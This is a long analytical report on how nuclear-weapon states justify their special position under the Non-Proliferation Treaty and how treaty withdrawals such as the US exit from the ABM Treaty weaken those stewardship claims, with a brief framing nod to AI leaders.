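# How irresponsible conduct by nuclear powers weakens their claim to stewardship, and what it implies for AI leaders

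## The nuclear bargain and the special responsibilities of great powers

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) has been in force since 1970, and almost every state belongs to it. Five members (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) hold nuclear weapons, and the others have promised never to acquire them. India, Pakistan and Israel, which also have nuclear weapons, never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

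An arrangement this unequal needs a justification. The five have usually said that they look after a dangerous technology responsibly and that the rest of the world is safer for it. In this report, a custodian is a state in that position, and a stewardship claim is its justification. Other states should judge the claim by how the custodian behaves. If it threatens its neighbours with the weapons or withdraws from agreements that limit them, other states have a reason to stop believing the claim. Governments and companies that lead in artificial intelligence now make similar claims, so the nuclear record is relevant to them too.

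### What each side promised

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published in full by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), separates the two classes of state by date. Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. China qualified because it had tested in 1964. India first tested in 1974, so it could join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state, which meant renouncing the weapons. The definition does not depend on how well a state guards its arsenal or what it threatens to do with it.

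Article I commits the nuclear-weapon states not to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone or help a non-nuclear-weapon state build them. Article II commits the non-nuclear-weapon states not to build or acquire them. Article III also requires them to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that no material goes from civil programmes into bombs. The nuclear-weapon states have no such duty, and each of them can block any amendment to the treaty. In return for accepting these terms, the non-nuclear-weapon states got a right to peaceful nuclear energy, with help in developing it (Article IV), and a promise about disarmament (Article VI).

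Diplomats commonly describe the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a bargain in which the nuclear-weapon states disarm and other states forgo nuclear weapons, though no article puts it in those terms. A passage that comes close is in the final document of the 2010 review conference, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Materials from Previous Review Conferences* (2026). It states that most states renounced nuclear weapons "in the context, inter alia," of the nuclear-weapon states' own legal commitment to disarm. The phrase "inter alia" (among other things) leaves room for other motives, and according to a note, the conference president is responsible for the passage, so it is not an agreed finding.

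Governments certainly had other motives for signing the treaty. John F. Kennedy had publicly worried that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and small states had at least as much reason to fear this as he did. If the nuclear powers fail to disarm, a government that signed mainly to keep its neighbours from getting nuclear weapons has lost less than one that signed for the sake of disarmament.

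Some governments did not accept the terms. When the UN General Assembly voted on the text in 1968, Albania, Cuba, Tanzania and Zambia voted against it and 21 states abstained, according to the list the IAEA published with the treaty. India, Brazil and France were among those that abstained, even though the text classed France as a nuclear-weapon state. France and China did not join until 1992.

### What Article VI leaves open

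Article VI, a single sentence, commits each party "to pursue negotiations in good faith" on effective measures to end the nuclear arms race at an early date and to bring about nuclear disarmament. The negotiations must also cover a treaty on general and complete disarmament, which means eliminating national armed forces beyond what a state needs for internal order.

Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty commits nuclear-weapon states to less than people often suppose. It requires them only to "pursue" negotiations in good faith, so a state that negotiated honestly for fifty years and agreed on nothing could say that it had complied. The phrase "at an early date" applies to ending the arms race, and the article sets no date for nuclear disarmament. In the preamble, the parties look forward to eliminating nuclear arsenals "pursuant to a Treaty on general and complete disarmament", which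 lets a nuclear-weapon state argue that it can give up its last warheads only when armies are disbanded too. IAEA inspectors check whether non-nuclear-weapon states keep their promise, but nobody has the job of checking compliance with Article VI. The parties can only meet every five years to review one another's record.

The duty also falls on "each of the Parties", including the non-nuclear ones. Considine and Souter (2021), in *State Responsibilities and International Nuclear Politics*, point out that in practice states treat it as a particular duty of the nuclear-weapon states, and that many non-nuclear-weapon states accuse them of failing in it. Considine and Souter also describe a proposal by the political scientist Scott Sagan to share the work among all parties, as the wording implies. Nuclear-weapon states would accept some symbolic inspections, and the others would help pay for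 verification and put tighter limits on their fuel plants. They object that this treats the obstacle as mainly technical and asks more of the states that already feel cheated.

### The 1995 extension

The NPT originally had a term of 25 years. Under Article X, a majority of the parties would then decide at a conference whether to extend it indefinitely or for fixed periods. This gave the non-nuclear-weapon states some leverage, because the nuclear-weapon states needed the treaty extended.

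The records of the NPT Review and Extension Conference (1995) list three rival drafts. Canada submitted one, for indefinite extension, on behalf of 103 states, and eight more signed up later. Mexico submitted another, and Indonesia and ten other states proposed a third, which three more joined. The treaty had 178 parties, so Canada's side already had the majority it needed. According to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament research group, the conference president, Jayantha Dhanapala of Sri Lanka, still put together a package of three decisions, which 174 states adopted without a vote. The Arab states, led by Egypt, held out for something on the Middle East and got a separate resolution calling for a zone there free of weapons of mass destruction. Since the winning side already had the votes, it seems to have made these concessions so that everyone would accept the result.

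As part of the bargain, the parties adopted a set of principles and objectives alongside the NPT Review and Extension Conference's *Decision on Strengthening the Review Process for the Treaty* (1995). Negotiators were to complete a comprehensive nuclear test ban by 1996 and immediately begin work on a treaty to end the production of fissile material, the uranium and plutonium used in bombs. The nuclear-weapon states were to make "systematic and progressive efforts" to reduce their arsenals, with elimination as the ultimate goal, and to exercise "utmost restraint" in testing until the ban took effect. China tested a weapon on 15 May, four days after the conference adopted these commitments, and again on 17 August, according to the Acronym Institute's report on the conference.

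The parties disagreed from the first day about what they had agreed to. The American ambassador, Thomas Graham, told the press that the extension was legally binding and the targets only "politically binding", and that the drafters had taken care not to make the extension conditional. According to the Acronym Institute's account, Indonesia's ambassador described the three decisions as equal parts of one package, and Iran's ambassador agreed. On Graham's reading, a custodian that misses the targets keeps everything it gained. He was probably right about the law, but that does little to answer the complaint, implied by the Indonesian and Iranian reading, that such a custodian would be keeping something it had not earned.

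### The World Court's opinion of 1996

A year later the International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, considered the General Assembly's question of whether international law permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons in any circumstance. Its answer, *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), is advisory, so it binds no state.

The judges split on the use of nuclear weapons. They found by eleven votes to three that existing law contained no comprehensive ban on the weapons. By seven to seven, with the president's casting vote, they held that threat or use would generally violate the law of armed conflict, but that they could not say whether it would be unlawful for a state whose very survival was at stake. The seven judges who voted against this second finding had opposing reasons. Judge Guillaume thought a state in that position was free to use the weapons and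 wanted the Court to say so, while Judges Koroma, Shahabuddeen and Weeramantry were the three who had also voted against the first finding.

The judges were unanimous on disarmament, the part of the opinion that matters most for the custodians. They held that states must negotiate in good faith on complete nuclear disarmament and must also bring those negotiations "to a conclusion". The Court described this as an obligation "to achieve a precise result", not just to behave in a certain way. At least in the judges' view, that closes the gap left by the verb "pursue". But the Court set no date, and the duty still falls on all the parties to the treaty, 182 of them at the time.

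Campaigners have since overstated the opinion. A factsheet by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, *International Court of Justice and its 1996 advisory opinion*, says the Court ruled that nuclear weapons "are generally illegal", but the judges ruled on threat and use, left an exception open and found no general prohibition. Peace and Health Blog's *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice on nuclear weapons* (2026) traces the 2017 ban treaty to that last finding, together with Article VI, on the grounds that states could write a prohibition if none existed.

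### The thirteen steps of 2000

By the 2000 review conference, states had only partly met the 1995 targets. The test ban had opened for signature on time, in September 1996, but was not yet in force. Talks on fissile material had not begun. According to the Arms Control Association's *2000 NPT Review Conference Final Document*, non-nuclear-weapon states opened the meeting by attacking the slow pace of disarmament, and the United States in particular for failing to ratify the test ban and for its missile defence plans.

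They came away with more than most observers had expected. Brazil, Egypt, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa, which work together as the New Agenda Coalition, pressed the five into stronger language than any earlier conference had agreed. The NPT Review Conference's *2000 NPT RevCon Final Document* (2000) has thirteen practical steps for carrying out Article VI, among them:

- an "unequivocal undertaking" by the nuclear-weapon states to eliminate their arsenals totally;
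- the principle of irreversibility, so that states do not go back on reductions and arms control measures;
- early entry into force of the test ban, and no test explosions in the meantime;
- preserving and strengthening the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, the 1972 agreement between Washington and Moscow that limited missile defences;
- a smaller role for nuclear weapons in security policy, with more openness about arsenals and fewer weapons ready for quick use.

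The list also includes general and complete disarmament as the ultimate objective, but in a separate step. The undertaking to eliminate nuclear arsenals does not depend on it, which weakens the argument that nuclear disarmament must wait for conventional disarmament.

The thirteen steps are weak on timing. The Arms Control Association's *NPT Review Conference Finds Consensus, Issues Document* notes that the five nuclear powers accepted no time frame for disarmament. The steps give only one figure, a hope of finishing a fissile material treaty within five years. Still, anyone can check several of the steps, such as whether a state remains in the ABM Treaty, which the United States left in 2002. Non-nuclear-weapon states soon used the list to check compliance. A later resolution, which the Disarmament and Security Centre reproduces, expressed "deep concern at the limited progress" on the steps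 and insisted that every party answer for its obligations. This criticism is conditional, because the critics still accept the bargain and accuse its custodians of breaking their side of it.

### Why great powers have duties of their own

The idea that the bomb brings special duties is older than the NPT. In 1945 Henry Stimson, the US Secretary of War, told President Truman that America's lead in developing it placed "a certain moral responsibility upon us". Stimson described a duty that a powerful state recognises in itself. In *The Anarchical Society* (1977), the scholar Hedley Bull treated such duties as a relation between states. He argued that a great power needs military strength of the first rank, but that other states must also accept that it has special rights and duties, and its own leaders must accept the duties. By this definition, Napoleonic France and Nazi Germany were not great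 powers despite their strength. The rights include a say in questions that affect the whole system, and the duties are to manage that system with other states' interests in view. Bull added in a 1980 essay that others may challenge a great power that neglects these duties.

Mlada Bukovansky, Ian Clark and four co-authors developed the idea of special responsibilities in *Special Responsibilities* (2012). *The Nuclear Responsibilities Primer* (Spilman, Cervasio and colleagues, 2024) quotes the book's definition of them as "a differentiated set of obligations", which states use to manage common problems in a world where they are equal in law but very unequal in strength. Assigning heavier duties to the strong lets states deal with this inequality without giving up the principle of legal equality, which none of them wants to abandon. It also gives weaker states a reason to tolerate the privileges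 of the strong, and grounds for complaint when the strong neglect their duties.

Kenneth Waltz, the leading realist theorist, argued that responsibility simply follows power. States manage the affairs of the international system if they are strong enough and benefit from doing so. He applied the same reasoning to nuclear weapons, arguing that any state that has them faces overwhelming incentives to handle them carefully, whatever its culture or form of government. Considine and Souter report that he dismissed talk of more and less responsible nuclear states as "wild rhetoric".

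*Nuclear proliferation* (2012), a chapter by Bukovansky and her co-authors, tests Waltz's claim against the case of nuclear weapons. It concedes that the claim should hold there if it holds anywhere, but finds that the case does not fit. The NPT created a legal distinction between states that others recognised as nuclear-weapon states and states that consented to forgo the weapons. Expectations about what each group owed the other, some of them older than the treaty, became attached to that distinction and shaped what either group could legitimately do. The chapter concludes that a powerful state cannot simply assert special responsibilities, because those to whom it addresses the claim have to recognise them.

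The nuclear powers evidently valued other states' acceptance. In 1995 they made concessions to win a consensus when a majority would have been enough, and in 2000 they accepted an "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their arsenals. A follower of Waltz could reasonably argue that capability settled the matter, because the 1967 cut-off date only certified the states that already had the bomb and the weaker states signed what the superpowers gave them. But that doesn't explain the later concessions. How much the nuclear powers valued acceptance is less clear, because neither concession obliged them to scrap any warheads by a given date.

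Nuclear and non-nuclear states also disagree about what the special duties are. In January 2022 the five nuclear-weapon states described avoiding war among themselves and reducing strategic risks as their "foremost responsibilities". Most non-nuclear-weapon states would put disarmament first, but the statements that Spilman and colleagues collected from NPT meetings show disagreement over who owes it. South Korea and Malaysia assign the duty to all five. The European Union, which includes France, assigns it to the two states with the largest arsenals. South Africa extends it to states protected by an ally's nuclear weapons. William Walker, who has written in favour of the idea of responsible nuclear states, saw the danger in letting nuclear powers choose their own duties. Considine and Souter quote him comparing them to alcoholics who resist demands to stop drinking by insisting that they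 have it under control.

### Status, power and recognition

"Nuclear power" can mean three different things, and misconduct does not touch them all equally.

Legal status under the NPT is the most secure part of a custodian's position. It rests on a test before 1967, which no later behaviour can undo. The treaty has no procedure for removing the status, and the five nuclear-weapon states could block any amendment that created one. Material power is nearly as independent of reputation, because a warhead works whether or not other states trust its owner. But those states control recognition, meaning their acceptance that the custodian's special position is rightful. A custodian can therefore lose recognition while keeping its status and arsenal, and the loss may be barely visible from outside.

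India also shows that a state can have nuclear weapons and some recognition as a responsible power without having the legal status. In 2005 President George W. Bush declared India a responsible nuclear state as part of an agreement on civil nuclear cooperation, but its position under the treaty did not change. Governments can differ on whether to recognize a custodian, so it makes little sense to say that a custodian simply has recognition or lacks it.

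Recognition is also hard to observe. A state may stay in the NPT because it accepts the custodians' position, because it depends on one of them for protection, or because it wants its neighbours to remain unarmed, so continued membership is weak evidence of recognition. Governments' statements about the custodians, their votes and the new treaties they sign are better evidence, though diplomats sometimes protest to please an audience at home.

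## How misconduct is supposed to cost a great power its standing

As Gaskarth recalls in *Rising Powers, Responsibility, and International Society* (2017), Hedley Bull held that great powers cannot expect special rights unless they also perform special duties. Getting from a neglected duty to a lost position takes several steps:

1. A custodian claims special rights, such as keeping weapons that other states have forgone.
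2. It accepts a standard of conduct in return.
3. It acts against that standard.
4. Other states attribute the act to it as a choice.
5. They withdraw their recognition.

If any step in the argument fails, a custodian can behave badly and keep its standing. Diplomats do use at least parts of this argument. BASIC (2024), a London think tank, studied how governments talked about responsibility at Non-Proliferation Treaty meetings between 2000 and 2023. It found that governments used the word to assign blame, to describe obligations, and to claim or dismiss a state's identity as a responsible one.

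### Where the argument can fail

Brixey-Williams and Wheeler (2020), in *Nuclear Responsibilities*, report that officials of every declared nuclear power have at some time called their state a responsible one. If a state said only that it was strong enough to keep the weapons, it would have no standing to lose, because others could fear it but could not accuse it of breaking a promise.

The standard is a weaker part of the argument. The custodian must have accepted it, and other states must be able to tell when the custodian has broken it. In July 1968, two weeks after the signing of the NPT, President Lyndon Johnson sent disarmament negotiators a message that the United States and the Soviet Union had "a special responsibility to head off a strategic arms race". Anyone with a count of the warheads could check whether they had met it. Article VI of the treaty is much vaguer. According to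 Brixey-Williams and Wheeler, the five nuclear-weapon states read it as letting them keep their weapons until they alone judge that conditions are right for giving them up. On that reading, other states have little basis for saying that the five have broken it.

Even a clear breach may have an excuse. The nuclear powers say it would be irresponsible to disarm before security conditions allow it, and a government does owe its citizens protection. Other governments then have to decide whether the excuse is sincere, which is difficult because a nuclear power can point to some threat in almost any year.

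Other states must also hold the custodian answerable for the act. Rivalry makes this harder, because each rival presents its actions as a response to the other, and its allies have reasons to believe it. Asking whether the custodian chose the act may also be too narrow a test. In 2004 Pakistan passed an export-control law in which it called itself a responsible nuclear-weapon state. That same year it emerged that the Pakistani scientist A.Q. Khan had run a network smuggling nuclear technology. Pakistan's government denied having authorised him. Brixey-Williams and Wheeler still think that the affair, together with worries about terrorists reaching the arsenal, has hurt Pakistan's chances of gaining the acceptance that India won. Either other states disbelieved the denial, or they also held carelessness against Pakistan.

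For a breach to damage a custodian's standing, other states must also see it as evidence of the custodian's character. Gaskarth distinguishes between responsibility as a quality of particular actions and responsibility as part of an actor's identity, which persists across situations. Recognition concerns identity, so a custodian can keep its standing after one lapse by presenting it as out of character, but repeated similar lapses are harder to explain away.

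Finally, someone has to be able to act on the judgement. In 2014 the Marshall Islands brought a case against the nuclear powers at the International Court of Justice over their failure to disarm, and the Court dismissed it for lack of jurisdiction without considering the merits. Some of the other governments that might object depend on American nuclear weapons for protection, so although they may well have doubts about the custodian, they have good reasons not to voice them.

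Gaskarth notes a broader objection that great powers regularly behave irresponsibly and international society survives anyway. This counts against the idea that order depends on their good behaviour, but it leaves open whether a particular power keeps its recognition, since states can go on trading with a power whose special position they no longer accept. Ken Booth, a scholar Gaskarth cites, compares the great powers to gangsters. If he is right, weaker states have only ever submitted to the great powers and never recognised their special position, so there is no recognition for misconduct to take away.

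### Bull's charges against the superpowers

Bull himself made an accusation of this kind in his 1980 essay "The Great Irresponsibles?". Hoffmann (1986) summarised the charges in *Hedley Bull and his contribution to international relations*. Bull thought the United States was ill fitted to the traditional role of a great power because of its peculiar past and its tendency to preach its own vision to others. He accused both superpowers of instinctively believing that virtuous intentions could cancel out the menace of superior power. He also thought both depended too little on the world economy and suffered from the self-absorption of very large societies.

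Such traits would matter in a manager of world affairs because a state that needs little from others has less reason to consider their interests, and one that is sure of its own virtue will not understand why anyone fears it.

We can compare the essay with the five steps. Both superpowers had taken on a managing role, and Bull gave them some credit for it. Hoffmann reports that Bull welcomed the "rules of the game" they worked out in the 1960s and 1970s, and counted the NPT among their arrangements for keeping the peace. Bull judged them by their duty to manage the system with other states' interests in view, and Johnson's message of 1968 suggests that the US government, at least, had accepted something like this duty for nuclear weapons.

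The breach is harder to identify, because most of the charges Hoffmann lists concern traits rather than acts. One is the very large size of the superpowers' societies, which neither government chose. On Hoffmann's account, Bull came closer to judging the superpowers unfit than to finding them guilty of misconduct. Bull discussed their conduct more in other writings. He blamed their constant escalation of the arms race for encouraging other states to build the bomb, and by the mid-1980s each had something like 10,000 strategic warheads. But he did not always blame them equally. He thought that the United States had repudiated détente and seemed to be seeking superiority, and that Soviet policy was probably defensive.

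Hoffmann connects Bull's disillusionment to his late support for a West European power that could defend itself and balance both superpowers. Bull also believed that Europe, with its colonial past and its guilt about it, was uniquely qualified to reach an accommodation with the Third World. Hoffmann suggests that if neither superpower could be a trustee for mankind, perhaps Europe could.

Bull wanted a better trustee, and he had little patience with proposals for unilateral or general disarmament. But Hoffmann remarked that the Europeans had neither the capacity nor the will for the role, and Bull himself thought that only the Soviet Union could balance American power. He believed that somebody had to act as trustee, but he could name no one else who was ready to do it.

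### Conditional criticism and categorical denial

Bull accused the superpowers of doing badly what he thought great powers ought to do, so his criticism depended on their misconduct. Critics of this kind have to believe that a state can, in principle, hold nuclear weapons responsibly. They must also show that the state they accuse accepted a standard and broke it.

Categorical denial is the position that no state can hold the technology responsibly, however it behaves. Considine and Souter set out several arguments for it. Some writers point to accidents, miscalculation and the role of luck in past crises, and conclude that no amount of responsible behaviour can remove the danger. Others object that deterrence means threatening to kill civilians, or that it curtails the freedom of the whole world's population even if nobody ever fires a weapon. None of these arguments depends on a state having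 broken a promise. Brixey-Williams and Wheeler quote Ban Ki-moon, then UN Secretary-General, as saying that there were no "right hands" for these "wrong weapons".

A nuclear power that kept every treaty, threatened nobody and reduced its arsenal on schedule would satisfy a conditional critic, but a categorical critic would still worry that a faulty warning system could start a war. One document in the United Nations records of the NPT argues along these lines that luck, rather than control procedures, averted catastrophe many times, and cites Robert McNamara, the US Secretary of Defense during the Cuban missile crisis, who said much the same. For a categorical critic, a near-disaster under a careful custodian is stronger evidence than one under a careless custodian, because more care might have prevented the second.

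*Just and Unjust Proliferation* (Bass, 2020) recounts the moral debate over nuclear deterrence in the 1980s, which had two kinds of critic. In 1983 the American Catholic bishops gave deterrence "a strictly conditioned moral acceptance", so American conduct could in principle have changed their minds. Conduct was irrelevant to the objection of the philosopher Anthony Kenny, who replied to arguments for deterrence that if a policy involves murder, we should not ask what good it will do.

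Bass proposes a standard of conduct that is deliberately hard to meet. His least bad nuclear state would acquire the weapons only to defend itself against a radical enemy, after exhausting its reasonable conventional and diplomatic options. It would answer to its own people and never use the weapons for blackmail or help others get them. It would also work actively to resolve its conflicts so that it could disarm quickly. Bass's criticism is conditional because a state could pass this test, though he concludes that the world's present nuclear arsenals do not. A critic this strict may say much the same about today's custodians as a categorical critic, but the two would disagree if a nuclear power began to reform.

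Misconduct can also turn governments that criticize how the nuclear powers behave into governments that reject their stewardship on principle. Considine and Souter trace the 2017 ban treaty partly to frustration with unfulfilled promises of disarmament. A government may thus reject stewardship because the nuclear powers broke their promises, even though its position, once adopted, does not depend on their conduct. Better conduct would then not be enough to regain its support.

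### How three custodians describe their own duties

France, the United Kingdom and the United States have tried to set the standard for responsible nuclear conduct themselves. On 29 July 2022, three days before an NPT review conference opened in New York, they submitted a working paper called *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States*. In it they recognise a "special charge to be responsible custodians of nuclear weapons" and to work for conditions that would allow the weapons' elimination.

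Much of the paper concerns safe handling and restraint. The three governments say that a state should consider using nuclear weapons only in extreme circumstances of self-defence, and they reject nuclear rhetoric meant to coerce, intimidate or blackmail. They promise to keep humans in control of decisions about use, to give leaders enough time to think in a crisis, and to guard the weapons against accidents and unauthorised detonation. They also maintain their moratoriums on nuclear tests. These commitments are useful, but the three governments promise only to continue or maintain eight of the fourteen listed practices, so they could say they already largely met the standard they drew up.

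They are less definite about disarmament. They support "reciprocal and verifiable" arms control treaties and continue to "explore" the problems that states would have to solve before eliminating the weapons. They give no dates or numbers, and they do not repeat the "unequivocal undertaking" of 2000. They mention modernisation only as something to be open about and do not mention withdrawal from treaties.

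The three governments do condemn nuclear threats. A ministerial statement published by the UK government repeats their demand that Russia stop its "irresponsible and dangerous" rhetoric and behaviour. The demand had a fair basis, because Russia had joined them and China in January 2022 in affirming that "nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". But condemning a rival's threats while saying little about their own failings is unlikely to satisfy a non-nuclear-weapon state whose main complaint is about disarmament.

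Other custodians are just as selective. Considine and Souter point out that Britain stresses having the smallest arsenal of the five, while China stresses its policy of never using nuclear weapons first. India cites its non-proliferation record, and the United States has emphasised the secure management of fissile material. In their account, a state that calls itself "responsible" is claiming to be fit to have nuclear weapons, and other states can affirm or deny that claim. If they are right, the three governments' paper is a request for recognition that those governments cannot grant themselves. Considine and Souter also cite Jan Ruzicka's observation that almost any state can call itself responsible, because some people use the word for keeping the peace through deterrence and others for giving up nuclear weapons.

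When nuclear powers call themselves responsible, others can use that claim to ask more of them. The European Leadership Network (2025), a think tank, argued that the three powers' claim to be responsible gave them a particular responsibility to take the lead on nuclear fail-safe measures. It suggested that France could be more open about its safety and security arrangements at NPT meetings, and that Britain could tell Parliament and the public more. These requests are modest and concern safety, the subject the three powers are already most willing to discuss.

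### Whether blame gets in the way

Brixey-Williams and Wheeler think that a "chronic culture of blame" creates distrust that holds back both disarmament and efforts to reduce the risk of war. In their account, rival nuclear powers blame one another for the lack of progress on disarmament, and non-nuclear-weapon states blame all of them for neglecting Article VI. The nuclear powers reply that their critics make unrealistic demands and do too little to improve international security. BASIC's *Nuclear Responsibilities and the NPT* (2025) found that governments still frequently invoke responsibility to justify their own practices while criticising those of others.

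BASIC and the University of Birmingham offer an alternative called the nuclear responsibilities approach. Participants first examine how they understand their own state's responsibilities. They then meet people from other states and try to see themselves as those people see them, in the hope of agreeing on what each owes. The organisers do not rule on whose claims are right. Between 2018 and 2020 they tried the method with officials and outside experts in London, Tokyo, Kuala Lumpur, The Hague and São Paulo, then brought representatives of the five groups together in London.

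Britain has kept using it, with national roundtables in 2018, 2021 and 2025 (BASIC, *Strengthening dialogue in the Non Proliferation Treaty*, 2026). *Exploring the United Kingdom's Nuclear Responsibilities* (Cervasio, 2022) describes a British dialogue with fourteen participants from the Foreign Office, the Ministry of Defence and civil society.

Such meetings can show whether people find the method useful, but not whether blame had held back disarmament, which might have stalled because the nuclear powers wanted to keep their weapons. The trial also included only one nuclear-weapon state. Brixey-Williams and Wheeler say they left talks between hostile nuclear powers for later because these would be harder. Their funders included the British government's Counter Proliferation and Arms Control Centre, and Britain is one of the states that would benefit if others stopped asking who had failed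 to disarm.

The 2000 review conference is some evidence against Brixey-Williams and Wheeler's recommendation to suspend blame. It opened with attacks on the nuclear powers' record and still ended in agreement on the thirteen steps, so blame did not prevent progress and may have helped it. Non-nuclear-weapon states also have few other ways to enforce Article VI, since no inspector checks compliance with it. If they suspended blame, a nuclear power could break its commitments with little risk of losing its recognition as a custodian.

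Brixey-Williams and Wheeler are more persuasive about the nuclear powers' accusations against one another. When Washington and Moscow call each other irresponsible, each gives itself a reason to put off its own obligations. A non-nuclear-weapon state that does not rely on an ally's nuclear weapons for protection has no such obligation to put off, so the nuclear powers cannot dismiss its criticism as easily.

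## Leaving treaties: ABM, INF, New START and the test ban

A government that leaves a treaty has to announce it, so other states can find out without inspectors. Since 2001 the United States has left the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. Russia suspended New START, the last treaty that limited the two largest arsenals, and withdrew its ratification of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT). New START expired in February 2026 and nothing has replaced it.

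All four treaties let a party withdraw if it decides that its supreme interests are at risk. A nuclear power can therefore leave lawfully and still break a promise it made elsewhere. The ABM, INF and New START treaties were between Washington and Moscow alone, so other governments had no say in whether they survived. They could only make statements and vote on resolutions at the United Nations, and those statements and votes show whom they blamed.

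### The ABM Treaty

The ABM Treaty of 1972 prohibited the United States and the Soviet Union from defending their whole territory against missiles. Each could keep interceptors at two sites, and from 1974 at only one. A state that doubts its missiles would get through is likely to build more, so the negotiators expected limits on defences to make limits on missiles easier to agree on. By the late 1990s many politicians in Washington wanted a national defence against a small attack from a country such as North Korea, but the treaty prohibited such a defence.

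Russia took the dispute to the UN General Assembly. In 1999, 2000 and 2001 it sponsored a resolution, with Belarus and China, that called on both parties to preserve and strengthen the treaty through full and strict compliance. The Assembly's disarmament committee voted on it first and the full Assembly, where more of the small delegations were present, voted a few weeks later. The United Nations (1999) and the Acronym Institute's *UN First Committee Report* (2001) give most of the results:

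| Year | Committee (for–against–abstaining) | General Assembly (for–against–abstaining) |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 54–4–73 | 80–4–68 |
| 2000 | 73–3–65 | 88–5–66 |
| 2001 | 80–3–63 | 82–5–62 |

Only Albania, Israel and Micronesia voted with the United States in the Assembly in 1999, and Honduras joined them in 2000. The United States was less isolated than it looked, because more than sixty states abstained each time, including most of its allies. Australia, Canada, Germany and Japan abstained in both years. France voted for the resolution twice, then abstained in committee in 2001, saying that the world had changed.

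Even the seven members of the New Agenda Coalition, which then still included Sweden, were divided. Egypt, Ireland, Mexico and South Africa voted for the resolution in 1999, while Brazil, New Zealand and Sweden abstained. The country-by-country record in the UN General Assembly's *Preservation of and Compliance with the Treaty* (2000) shows the same split the following year.

Explaining why almost thirty European countries and Canada abstained in 2001, Germany said that they valued the ABM Treaty but that the resolution lacked the support of both treaty parties. By that test, the Assembly could never criticise a state over its own bilateral treaty if that state objected. Sweden agreed with Germany but also had doubts about the treaty itself. It worried about unilateral American deployment of missile defences, but thought the other states' preoccupation with "strategic stability" belonged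 to the Cold War and should not dictate how governments approached disarmament. A non-nuclear-weapon state could thus dislike American plans without wanting to defend an arrangement that kept the superpowers vulnerable to each other.

The American delegate told the committee that the ABM Treaty was a matter for its parties. Iran answered that the treaty's fate should not be left to two countries, because any change would affect everyone's security and could start a new arms race. Tajikistan agreed that what happened to the treaty concerned "every nation, small and large". Both were asking Washington to treat the treaty as something it held partly on behalf of other states, which is what a claim to stewardship implies.

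On 13 December 2001, two weeks after the Assembly's last vote, President Bush announced that he had given Russia formal notice of withdrawal (Bush 2001, *Remarks Announcing the United States Withdrawal From the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*). He said the treaty kept his government from developing defences against missile attacks by terrorists or hostile states. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdrawal From the ABM Treaty*, a withdrawing party had to give six months' notice and describe the "extraordinary events" that had jeopardised its supreme interests. The United States sent the notice to Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, and the withdrawal took effect on 13 June 2002.

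When the United States left the ABM Treaty, it broke a commitment it had made in 2000. One of the thirteen steps agreed at that year's NPT review conference was to preserve and strengthen the treaty. According to the Acronym Institute, the nuclear-weapon states had negotiated that language among themselves and asked for it to be included. They therefore could not say that the non-nuclear-weapon states had forced an unreasonable standard on them. The breach was also easy to establish, unlike most alleged breaches of Article VI, because withdrawing from the treaty contradicted the commitment to preserve it.

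When the NPT parties met in April 2002, the American ambassador, Eric Javits, said that his government no longer supported some of the conclusions of 2000. He cited the ABM Treaty and described the test ban as "another example of a treaty we no longer support". The Arms Control Association's *NPT States Convene for PrepCom, Discuss Treaty Implementation* counted both among the steps that the Bush administration had effectively abandoned. It also reported that a leaked Pentagon review, which discussed new nuclear weapons and listed countries they might be used against, had led delegations to question America's commitment to disarmament.

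Javits was at least candid. But the Clinton administration had made the promise less than two years earlier, and if a new president can cancel such a promise by saying he no longer supports it, other governments have little reason to make concessions in exchange for the next one. The New Agenda Coalition insisted in its paper for the same meeting that the undertakings of 2000 "have been given" and that carrying them out was still imperative. The paper is reproduced in the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons Preparatory Committee, New York*. A year later New Zealand's disarmament minister, Marian Hobbs, spoke for the coalition, and the Acronym Institute's *The NPT PrepCom 2003* (2003) printed her statement under a heading about the nuclear-weapon states' responsibility "to lead by example".

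### The case for the ABM withdrawal

There was a respectable case for the withdrawal. The treaty allowed it, and the United States followed the procedure. Russia, the only other state with a large arsenal at stake, took it calmly. RFE/RL (2001) reported the same day that President Putin called the decision a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security. The White House's *U.S. Welcomes Russia's Response to Decision on ABM Treaty* (2001) quoted him with approval and pointed to the deep cuts both countries had promised. Kile, in *Ballistic missile defence and nuclear arms control*, a chapter for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), wrote that the announcement was widely expected and did not undermine those commitments.

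In May 2002, three weeks before the ABM Treaty ended, Bush and Putin signed the Moscow Treaty, agreeing to cut each country's deployed strategic warheads to no more than 1,700 to 2,200 by the end of 2012. The end of the ABM Treaty did not set off an immediate arms race.

The Moscow Treaty was a weak substitute in other ways. It had no inspections of its own, it let each side store the warheads it removed, and its limit applied only on 31 December 2012, the day the treaty was due to expire. Sweden had said in the 2001 debate that reductions should be made through formal agreements that were "verifiable, transparent and irreversible". The Moscow Treaty was a formal agreement, but it did little to make reductions verifiable and nothing to make them irreversible, although irreversibility was another of the thirteen steps.

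The "extraordinary events" used to justify the withdrawal were also open to question. The attacks of September 2001 had made Americans feel vulnerable, but the attackers had used airliners, not missiles. Joseph Biden, who chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, said in remarks collected by the Acronym Institute that he saw no urgency. He argued that a missile can be traced to the country that launched it, so a missile attack was the threat the United States had least reason to fear. He expected the withdrawal to push China towards a considerably larger arsenal. China has since built one, though it may have had other reasons.

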